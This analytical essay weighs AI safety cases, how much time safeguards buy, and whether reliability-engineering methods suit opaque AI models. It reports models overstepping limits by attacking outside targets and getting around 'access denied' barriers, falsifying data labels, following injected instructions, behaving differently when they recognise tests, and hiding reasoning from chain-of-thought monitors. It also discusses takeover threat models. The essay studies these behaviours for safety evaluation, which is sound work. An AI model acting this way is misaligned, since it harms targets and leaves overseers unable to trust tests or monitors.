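The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the Nimrod's safety case only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, examined it in the Nimrod Review of 2009 and concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

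He traced much of the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. The people preparing the case treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer.

Leveson sees the same danger in the form of the safety case. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, she warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. She recommended that they try to show how the system could be unsafe, as analysts do in an STPA.

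In a related objection, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm how people think about risk and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing a safety case done badly, which engineers have long called "paper safety", meaning a document used to rubber-stamp a decision. They argue that a safety case done properly brings together evidence about risk throughout development.

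OpenAI's dissent report is meant to counter confirmation bias by making somebody responsible for finding the counter-arguments. But if the training team only has to reply, it can answer a serious objection with a weak paragraph and carry on. A stronger rule would keep the run on hold until the dissenter, or someone outside the team, agreed that the reply was adequate. This would take longer, but the added delay would fall on the runs whose arguments had the biggest gaps.

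### Confidence nobody can measure

The claim in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a disaster rate of one in ten million per year, which no company could confirm by watching the system run. After a period with no disaster, a statistician can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly rate is below about three divided by the number of years observed. Confirming a rate of one in ten million would therefore take about 30 million years without a disaster.

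The number must therefore come from the argument, which may be wrong. Suppose the case depends on ten independent claims, each with a 99 percent chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is about 90 percent. If the real risk of disaster is one in a thousand per year when any claim is false, the overall risk is about one in ten thousand per year. That is nearly a thousand times what the developer claimed, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

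Buhl and colleagues want developers to state how confident they are in each claim, but it is unclear how to combine these judgements. In 2017, the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that the methods could give implausible results. They thought the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help approve a critical system.

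A safety case can still be useful without a trustworthy final number. Once the developer has written down all ten claims, a reviewer can see which one is weakest and ask for more work on it. But someone must still decide how much doubt is acceptable. Without a number, a company under pressure can relax its standard a little each time, perhaps without noticing. It would help to agree in advance on specific findings that rule out approval, such as a successful escape from the training environment.

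### The developer as judge

In the British offshore industry, the operator writes the safety case and a regulator decides whether to accept it. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the company writes the case and its own executives hold the vetoes. Those executives are also responsible for products and release dates, so they lose something by refusing. Mowshowitz would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that the power isn't confined to one level of management.

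There is some evidence that this conflict affects decisions. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* carries New York Times reporting on two employees who told executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to keep the releases on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took safety concerns seriously but recognised a need to move faster on security.

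The dissent report also depends on people feeling free to dissent. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI dismissed the three in October 2026, and that they warned this could discourage colleagues from speaking openly. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking rules on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. Even if that is right, an employee who believes the researchers may write a milder report.

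Independent review is the usual remedy, and OpenAI took a step towards it in November by signing agreements with four outside organisations whose work, in its words, is "complementing our safety cases". According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining claims that a safety case might contain, for example that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, and that people could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

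Apollo will publish its findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Critics think the access is too narrow. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standard exists yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

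The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved BAE Systems' work without properly checking it or even reading the reports. Independent review is useful only if the reviewer has the time, skill and access to find the flaws, and if a negative verdict has consequences. The assessors at OpenAI can embarrass the company by publishing their findings, which gives it an incentive to listen, but a weaker one than a regulator's power to refuse permission.

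### When it delays anything

A safety case can delay dangerous capability only if it controls the work that produces that capability. During the transition period, it must cover training and the use of models in AI research, as well as release. Someone must also have the authority to withhold approval, and the work must stop until that person receives an adequate argument. If a company can get temporary approval while the case is under review, a slow review does not delay its work.

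How long the delay lasts depends on when the developer starts writing the safety case and what the case still lacks. Suppose a model takes four months to train and its safety case takes three months to write. Starting when training ends delays the release by three months, while working on the case during training may not delay it at all. The approach Feakins and colleagues recommend could therefore produce better safety cases and less delay. The company would still do more safety work before each step in capability, which may be worth more than a delay of a few months.

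Long delays happen when a safety case needs an argument that nobody yet knows how to make. If the developer can't show that its monitors would catch a model that was hiding its intentions, hiring more people to write the case won't help. The run has to wait for the research. A company with an expensive computing cluster sitting idle will be tempted to accept a weaker argument, so the rule is hardest to enforce when it would delay the run the most.

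OpenAI's conduct so far is only partial evidence that the burden of proof has moved. The company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra but withheld it after tests found deception and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorised. An ordinary testing programme could have led to the same decision, because the tests had found a fault. OpenAI's August hold on its largest planned training run is closer to what a safety case requires. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". But the hold came after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's next model might have critical hacking abilities, so the company already had strong reasons to stop.

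## How much time could a given cut in risk buy, and what is that time worth?

Monitors, safety cases and holds on training can all lower the hazard rate. How much time that buys depends on how the rate would otherwise have changed. If it would have stayed constant, cutting it *k*-fold multiplies the expected wait for a catastrophe by *k*. At 2 percent a month, for example, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 50 percent in about three years. After a tenfold cut, to 0.2 percent a month, that takes about 29 years. I invented these figures, and those in the examples of growing risk that follow, for illustration.

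During the transition period the hazard rate is more likely to grow, because companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones. If it doubles every *d* months, a safeguard that halves it buys *d* months, because the rate takes that long to return to its earlier level.

In symbols, a rate that starts at *r* reaches a dangerous level *L* after *d* × log₂(*L*/*r*) months. Dividing the starting rate by *k* adds *d* × log₂(*k*) months to that, whatever level one has in mind. A tenfold cut amounts to about 3.3 halvings, which gives the middle row of this table:

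| Cut in the hazard rate | Months bought if the rate doubles every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Tenfold | 7 | 13 | 40 |
| Hundredfold | 13 | 27 | 80 |

If the monthly risk of catastrophe starts at 2 percent and doubles every four months, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent in about 11 months. Safeguards that cut the risk tenfold would delay that point to about 24 months, whereas the same cut would delay it by decades if the risk stayed constant. A second tenfold cut would add only about 13 months.

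One-off cuts in risk are therefore a poor way to gain a long delay. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. To delay a given level of danger by the same ten years with a single improvement in safeguards alone, engineers would have to cut the hazard rate about a billionfold if it doubles every four months, or about a thousandfold if it doubles every year. Otherwise, they must keep improving the safeguards, or someone must slow the growth of the hazard rate. With a four-month doubling time, safeguards would have to improve eightfold every year just to hold the rate steady.

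The formula can also overstate the benefit of safeguards, because it treats a tenfold cut in risk as staying tenfold while models improve. If next year's model can get around the monitor, the benefit ends when the company switches to it.

### How faster development uses up the gain

Suppose the hazard rate doubles every four months and would reach an unacceptable level in 12 months. That timeline is plausible for at least one kind of disaster. Amodei worries that, 6 to 12 months after his September essay, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet.

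A tenfold cut moves the date from 12 months to about 25. Now suppose the company treats its better safeguards as a reason to develop faster:

| Doubling time after the cut | Date of the dangerous level | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 25 months | about 13 months |
| 3 months | about 19 months | about 7 months |
| 2 months | under 13 months | less than 1 month |

At a doubling time of two months, nearly all the gain is gone. Below about 1.9 months, the danger arrives sooner than it would have with the old safeguards and the old pace.

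Faster development counts against the safeguards only if they made the speed-up possible. If automated research would have shortened the doubling time to two months anyway, then without the safeguards the dangerous level would have arrived after only six months. The safeguards would still have bought more than six months.

Measurements of AI progress, such as how often the length of task that models can complete doubles, don't give the value of *d*, because the hazard rate may not double each time capability does. A model that is twice as capable may be no more dangerous if oversight has kept up, or many times more dangerous if it has just become able to deceive its overseers.

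Nobody has measured the hazard rate, let alone how fast it grows. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, notes that even METR's risk report, for which companies volunteered access, contains no quantitative estimate of risk. The table therefore shows how much the time gained depends on the growth rate, but a company can't use it to work out how many months its safeguards have added.

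### From 75 percent to 40

*How to pace the US frontier* gives a numerical example for the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, going through this period at full speed takes a year and a half and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover.

The alternative is a regime based on safety cases. Outside assessors with employee-level access estimate how much risk each company will pose over a coming period, and the government sets a limit. A company can stay under the limit by slowing down, choosing a safer design that costs more to run, or withdrawing a model that has misbehaved. The AI Futures Project supposes that this could reduce the chance of takeover to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China.

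Comparing the two percentages understates the cut. Monthly risks don't simply add up, because a catastrophe can happen only if none has happened already, so the better comparison is between cumulative hazards, where the hazard rate is added up over the whole period. For a probability *P*, the cumulative hazard is −ln(1 − *P*), which is 1.39 for 75 percent and 0.51 for 40 percent. The regime therefore removes 63 percent of the cumulative hazard, reducing it by a factor of about 2.7.

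A one-off cut of that size would buy about six months if the hazard rate doubled every four months, and about 17 months if it doubled every year. These figures are rough because some of the regime's benefit comes from slower development.

These figures rest on judgement. The AI Futures Project says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is, and gives the figures only "for the sake of example". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper mainly about racing laboratories, treats a 75 percent risk as the upper end of a range and also tries 25 percent. Starting from 25 percent, the same proportional cut lowers the risk to 10 percent, a reduction of 15 percentage points compared with 35 in the original example. People who accept that the regime works as described can therefore still disagree widely about how much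 it is worth.

The AI Futures Project also converts the 40 percent into a monthly ceiling on risk. Assuming three frontier companies, it gets an average of roughly 1 percent a month, apparently for each company. At that rate, the three would accumulate a hazard of 0.51, equivalent to a probability of about 40 percent, in 17 months, which is about as long as the full-speed takeoff. If the regime lengthened the takeoff to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6 percent a month.

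Even the lower ceiling of 1 percent is very lax by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. But it thinks companies might find even 1 percent extremely hard to meet, because during a rapid takeoff the next training run could produce a more capable model than anyone had planned for.

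In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the chance of AI takeover is 75 percent with almost no dedicated safety effort and 7 percent with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. But the plans differ in political support as well as time, so the gap between them doesn't give the value of ten years alone.

### What another month is worth

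Extra time lowers risk only through what people do with it. In Gan's model, an extra month lets safety knowledge accumulate, which lowers the danger at every later level of capability, but it also adds a month of risk from running existing models. He calls the difference between these two effects the value of a month and measures it in cumulative hazard.

With the AI Futures Project's figures as inputs, the knowledge gained in one more month of a full-speed takeoff lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.11, and the longer exposure raises it by about 0.03. The extra month therefore gives a net reduction of about 0.08, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

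The answer depends heavily on how productive safety research is, and Gan did not measure that. He chose the value that makes a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff lower the risk to 40 percent. His results for other values show how much is at stake:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of Gan's baseline | 86% | 60% |
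| Baseline | 75% | 40% |
| One and a half times the baseline | 51% | 15% |

Months late in the takeoff may be worth more than early ones. Gan assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. Cumulative hazard then grows by an average of about 0.02 a month for the first 15 months and about 0.35 a month for the last three, which means about a 29 percent chance of catastrophe in each of those three months. The AI Futures Project also thinks late time is more valuable, partly because the AI systems available to help with alignment will be smarter by then. It therefore prefers ceilings on risk to a fixed limit on the share of computing power spent on capability research, since a fixed limit would cause most of its delay while capabilities were still relatively low.

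Amodei argues that alignment research can be more productive in 2026 than it could in 2023. He says slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria, because the models could not yet act coherently as agents. If he is right, a month of research in 2026 is worth far more than a month in 2023, even with the same staff.

Some safety work has to wait. Steven Byrnes's essay *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, online by early 2023, gives the example of working out what a bug in each line of an AGI's code would do, which nobody can do until the code exists. He calls such work endgame safety, but denies that it is a reason to reach the endgame sooner. He argues that hurrying there is like putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for several years and then waking them up. The late work would get done either way, but the work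 they could have done in the meantime would be lost.

Byrnes also rejects the idea of saving resources for the end. Researchers will know more about AGI by then, but they will be in a severe rush, and hiring ten times as many people won't make the work go ten times as fast. He expects conceptual research to take years, and winning broad agreement on its results could take years more. Researchers may also see a problem without knowing how to fix it. A team that finds its model is deceptive might only train it to hide the deception better, or might discover that its whole approach was wrong when there is no time left to start again.

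Amodei's argument is strongest for experiments on misbehaving agents, which nobody could have run on the models of 2023. It is much weaker for theory, building research tools and training new researchers, because a slowdown in 2023 would have given all three more time. If the remaining obstacle is conceptual, the extra year or two he wants could also be too short. Larsen and colleagues' guess of a five- to tenfold gain suggests that AI assistants might compress years of conceptual work into months. But experiments are probably easier to automate than conceptual work, because it is easier to check whether an experiment worked.

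One reader replied to Byrnes that reaching the endgame sooner could still help, depending on who controls the models. Suppose three developers have the best systems today and one of them concentrates on safety. If five less careful developers catch up within two years, the share of automated research devoted to safety might fall from a third to an eighth. This is a fair objection to delay that doesn't limit the number of competitors. But it depends on the automated researchers being trustworthy and able to do the alignment work that matters.

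### Time with each generation of models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider how long researchers can use each generation of AI systems before the next replaces it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with the systems at each level of capability. They will probably make less safety progress at every level, and so be less prepared when they reach each dangerous one.

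The loss can exceed half, because some work has to start again with every model. Suppose a team needs a month to learn how to test and use a new model. It has three productive months with each model if a new one arrives every four months, but only one if one arrives every two.

Alignment research may depend on progress in frontier AI, because stronger models are better subjects to study and better research assistants. If so, slowing AI would slow alignment research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this serious counterargument before making their own case.

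Speed can still be harmful. Suppose each new generation doubles how much safety research people can do in a month. A developer that halves the time between generations still gets half as much safety research out of each one. To break even, it must double the safety work done per month at each level, for instance by running twice as many automated researchers and assigning a full share of them to safety. Even that wouldn't help with work that takes a fixed calendar time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to draw human and AI labour towards capabilities instead.

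They add that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, and an evaluation is of little use to a developer that can't hold back when the result is bad.

### When waiting only adds exposure

Delay does harm when safety research has stalled. Suppose a developer faces a 30 percent step risk and a state risk of 1 percent a month, as in the earlier example of a year's wait. If it learns nothing in that year, the total chance of disaster rises from 30 percent to about 38 percent. In Gan's model, the value of a month without safety learning is likewise negative at every pace of research he considers.

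*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the broadest case against long waits. It compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most illness, so in the paper's model every month of waiting is a loss even if no AI system ever causes harm. On this view, delaying the launch makes sense only if it is likely to become safer soon.

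In this model, an early launch is best when safety progress is very fast, because a long wait is unnecessary, or very slow, because waiting gains too little. Intermediate rates of progress give the longest waits, though most of these are still under ten years. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the model's best option is never to launch. For many settings, Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

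Bostrom's conclusions depend on counting only people alive today. Someone who also gives weight to future generations will care much more about avoiding extinction than about the launch date, and his earlier work found that this view could justify very long delays. The same basic trade-off still applies, but the harm from waiting counts for less.

Bostrom cites a stopping rule from a 2021 model by Damon Binder, under which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard rate. In the example above, a month of waiting takes away 1 percent of the developer's chance of coming through safely, so it is worthwhile only if that month's research raises the chance of taking the step safely from 70 percent to at least 70.7 percent.

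The rule shows why safety engineering and safety research are worth more together. Suppose research removes 5 percent of the remaining step risk each month, and the developer keeps running the same models while it waits, so the state risk stays constant. At a state risk of 1 percent a month, the developer should wait about a year, which lowers the total chance of disaster only from 30 percent to about 26 percent. If engineers first cut the state risk to 0.1 percent a month, the best wait is about four and a half years, and the total falls to about 7 percent. That benefit depends on research removing risk at the same rate for years and on rivals leaving the developer free to wait.

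## Do the methods work on a system that nobody fully understands?

The estimates of time gained all assume that safeguards cut the hazard rate by some factor. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power can often justify such a factor because they know how their machines work. But AI developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, and nobody can yet fully explain why a model behaves as it does.

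Joshua Achiam, who by early 2026 was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, doesn't think this excuses ignoring other fields. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that people worried about extinction from AI had rejected the safety practices of other professions wholesale, and called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such smart people had ever made. He said he was worried too. A year later he asked for a written specification, hundreds of pages long, that listed specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each use of an AI system.

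Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replied that the rejection was not a mistake. He thinks the methods Achiam admires depend on knowledge about AGI that nobody has.

### What engineers know before they trust a machine

Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. He doesn't claim to be an expert in high-reliability engineering, but his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He thinks such work has four requirements besides careful assembly and an organisation that investigates its near misses. The table compares a sensor with his main example, an AGI that founds and runs a company by itself.

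| Requirement | A sensor | An AGI that runs a company |
|---|---|---|
| A specification for every situation that matters | Report one quantity every few milliseconds, within set limits on noise and drift | Invent products and methods that nobody has thought of yet |
| A known environment | Set ranges of temperature, vibration and radiation | A world that other AGIs are also changing |
| A model that predicts performance | Calculations that lead from the tolerance of each part to the accuracy of the whole | No theory that leads from the system's internal workings to its decisions |
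| Tests that check the model | Measurements in vacuum chambers and centrifuges, compared with the predictions | Safe trials that cannot reproduce the freedom it will have in use |

The last two requirements work together. Engineers design their tests to produce a lot of data because, even when a device passes, a mismatch with their predictions can reveal something they overlooked. The solar probe's sensor worked the first time, although nobody could test it inside the sun's atmosphere beforehand. Its builders understood it well enough to predict how it would behave there. Without that kind of understanding, engineers can infer little from a passed test about how a device will behave in other conditions.

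Nobody could write a specification for an AGI that runs a company. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have told him how to run a modern cloud computing business, because he and his employees had not invented it yet. An AGI in his position would be valuable for the same kind of invention, which nobody could specify in advance. It would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check.

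Even so, Byrnes thinks something equally rigorous is necessary. The first time AGIs have a real opportunity to seize power, they must behave well, because people may not get a second chance. He calls the engineers' practices the bare minimum for making such a task "very difficult" rather than "hopeless". The specification would presumably describe an AGI's motives rather than its actions, but he says he doesn't know how to write one or test an AGI against it. He also says AI companies lack the ability, culture and time for this kind of engineering, and mostly lack the desire.

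The two men therefore disagree less about the standard than about whether a long list of behaviours could meet it.

### Writing down what must not happen

One reader of Byrnes's post cited STPA to argue that engineers need to specify only what must not happen, not everything a system should do. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, its designers must keep it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Another reader pointed out that the law already prohibits certain actions without prescribing how to run a company.

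Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AGI will obey prohibitions either. If it follows only the letter of the rules, it will find loopholes, however long the list. If it reliably follows their spirit, a single rule against doing bad things would be enough.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, holds a view closer to Achiam's. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he points out that countries govern themselves with hundreds of thousands of pages of rules, and with courts to settle conflicts between them. He wants AI systems to follow a detailed specification strictly where it is clear, and to act as ordinary people would find reasonable where it isn't. He doesn't think this requires fully understanding the system, since people already control corporations and complex software without fully understanding them. But he concedes that nobody yet knows how to make an AI comply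 when an adversary supplies part of its input.

Tests of one recent model provide some evidence on how well written prohibitions work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

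Adding one restriction therefore cut the rate about thirtyfold, which supports Achiam's side. The 60 runs support Byrnes, because they show what the model did where the rules had a gap. In another test, OpenAI put barriers such as "access denied" messages in Astra's way. The model tried to get round them in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and the model has clearly improved at following the spirit of a restriction, but a failure rate of about one in five is still far higher than an aviation engineer would accept.

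The STPA reply works best when an agent has a defined job and a fixed set of permissions. It becomes weaker when people can't recognise the dangerous state. For example, a company has to measure a model's abilities correctly to notice that the model has become too capable for its safeguards. If an AGI worked in a kind of business that nobody has imagined, analysts would also have to list dangers they cannot yet describe.

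### Dry track, cold rain

Another reader thought Byrnes was asking too much of engineering. Car engineers don't solve every problem cars cause for society, the reader argued, and AI engineers could likewise aim for very high success rates on narrow tasks, such as making a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time.

Byrnes compared this to designing a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour, and then driving it fast in cold rain. The car might work 99.99 percent of the time on the track and hardly ever in the rain. His central objection concerns distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which it is used. He calls a system reliable if it keeps doing a particular thing in a particular situation, and robust if it still works when the situation changes. He thinks language models are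 much more reliable than robust. Developers have made them very dependable at some tasks, but after years of work nobody had built one that users could not "jailbreak", or manipulate into ignoring its rules.

Ordinary reliability statistics don't settle whether these methods work on a system that nobody fully understands. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an engineer from the refining industry describes his discipline as managing the risk from equipment failure over the long term, using tools that include statistics and incident investigation. A pump's failure record helps predict how similar pumps will do in similar conditions, but it is much less useful for a pump that has been moved to the seabed.

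Apollo Research's tests of Astra, also in OpenAI's system card, show that a precise failure rate can be misleading even when only the instructions change. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs when the instructions explained the harm false labels would do. That result alone would give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in that set-up was below about 0.015 percent. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent, more than ten times that limit. Both rates are low compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's, which was 36 percent in 100 runs.

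Results on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an agent, show a similar gap. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of such attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed about 3 percent of the time. The security company Gray Swan used attacks from its own competitions and estimated a success rate of 8.5 percent over 15 tries, down from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume the resistance rate from its own tests will hold against somebody else's attacks.

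A more promising version of the narrow approach is to engineer the machinery around the AI. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested limiting computing power and installing a physically separate switch that cuts electricity to the data centre. Engineers can understand such a switch without understanding the AI. Another reader proposed confining the most capable systems to work that people can check, such as mathematical proofs, and added that containment might be worthwhile even if it eventually failed, because it could buy time for alignment research to advance.

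It partly answers Byrnes. The switch helps only if operators know when to use it, and they would have no reason to use it on an AI that showed no sign of trouble. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to build systems that act in the world without close supervision, and a theorem prover in a sealed room can't replace those systems.

### A data centre full of copies

Engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts, and one reader wanted to do the same with AI. If 99.9 percent of the instances in a data centre behave well, they could check and restrain the rest. Suppose three instances review every important action and the majority decides. If each is wrong one time in a thousand, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million.

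But instances of the same model are very unlikely to be independent. They share the same training, so a situation that misleads one may mislead them all, which is a common-cause failure. They can also influence one another. OpenAI gave models a browsing task with access to a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged in 27 percent and never followed the instructions. Engineers who rely on redundancy would need to know that Astra's result also holds against a capable instance trying to recruit others, which is a harder test than a fixed set of posts.

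Using different models as reviewers would help more than adding copies of one model. It would still leave open the same reader's question about who checks the reviewers.

### Small steps towards a large one

The remaining reply depends on progress being gradual. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can find and fix faults while the stakes are low, without a deep theory. Shah and colleagues base their plan on an assumption of this kind. Barak expects AGI to be largely a scaled-up version of current models, so lessons from today's systems should still apply. But Byrnes expects a different type of AI, one that learns continually as people do.

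He means his objection to apply even if AI systems improve smoothly, because they could still reach a point where, for the first time, they could take over if they tried. Earlier models would never have faced that choice, so testing them would not show whether the later ones were safe. Similarly, physicists who feared that a nuclear bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere could not find out whether it was safe by setting off a bomb a tenth as large, and then one twice as large as that.

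The analogy is too pessimistic about what small steps can reveal, because AI systems have shown plenty of warning signs, whereas a small bomb gives no hint that a larger one might ignite the atmosphere. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test with similar hacking problems and a decoy system that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to target this test, although it did penalise cheating across other tasks.

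That is iteration working as its supporters hope. Yet the same model went after outside targets in UK AISI's simulation, and OpenAI itself warns that the absence of attacks on two planted decoys doesn't establish that the model would respect limits elsewhere. Repeated testing and correction can greatly lower the rate of failures people have already seen, but they offer much less assurance about how a model will act when it first has the opportunity to do something irreversible.

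### When the model recognises the test

Tests are also less reliable when the system can detect them. A bridge carries the same load whether or not an inspector is watching, but a model might behave well only when it infers that it is being tested. Its behaviour in use could then differ from its behaviour in the test, even if the two environments were almost identical.

OpenAI's system card gives several measurements of how often this recognition appears in a model's written reasoning:

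| Tests | Model | Share of runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given this awareness and the three days Apollo had for its tests. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, notes that the true rate of misbehaviour may be higher, since Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did.

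A model that recognises tests could lead its developer to overestimate a safety gain, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, its developer will measure a rate of 1 percent. If the next model recognises 95 percent of them and is otherwise the same, the developer will measure 0.1 percent and may believe it has cut the risk tenfold. If the hazard rate doubles every four months, a real tenfold cut would offset about 13 months of growth, so the developer would wrongly believe it had gained that much time.

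At Astra's stated rates, the error would be only about twofold if recognition were equally likely in every test. It probably isn't, because a chance to seize control of a company's servers is harder to fake convincingly than a request to fix some code. Recognition may therefore be most common in the tests that matter most.

OpenAI's simulation was a serious attempt to make tests harder for models to recognise. The company took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past coding sessions and had the new model continue them, with another model simulating the results of its actions. A judge asked to pick the real session from each pair chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags after excluding every task where either model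 mentioned a test. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether UK AISI's hacking exercise was a simulation, and the institute doesn't know how far this affected the model's actions. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly judged to be fake, the 60 bad runs are weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. UK AISI urges similar caution about a separate study, in which it gave models a chance to continue sabotaging AI safety research. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time, and its Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 may have better values or be better at recognising tests, or the scenarios may have missed the relevant behaviour.

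### Reading the reasoning

If behaviour in tests is weak evidence, developers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) cites an expert who said that reading it was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack.

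OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. In one experiment, the company instructed Astra to attack a decoy while a monitor read its reasoning but could not see its actions. When the instructions did not mention the monitor, the monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading, without asking it to avoid detection, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every attack.

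OpenAI attributes most of the decline in ordinary conditions to shorter reasoning and less need to put reasoning into words, so the decline need not mean that Astra is scheming. UK AISI estimated that Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics problems, without written reasoning, was about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Harder work still left visible traces. When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly do a difficult calculation alongside a coding task, a monitor with full access always detected it.

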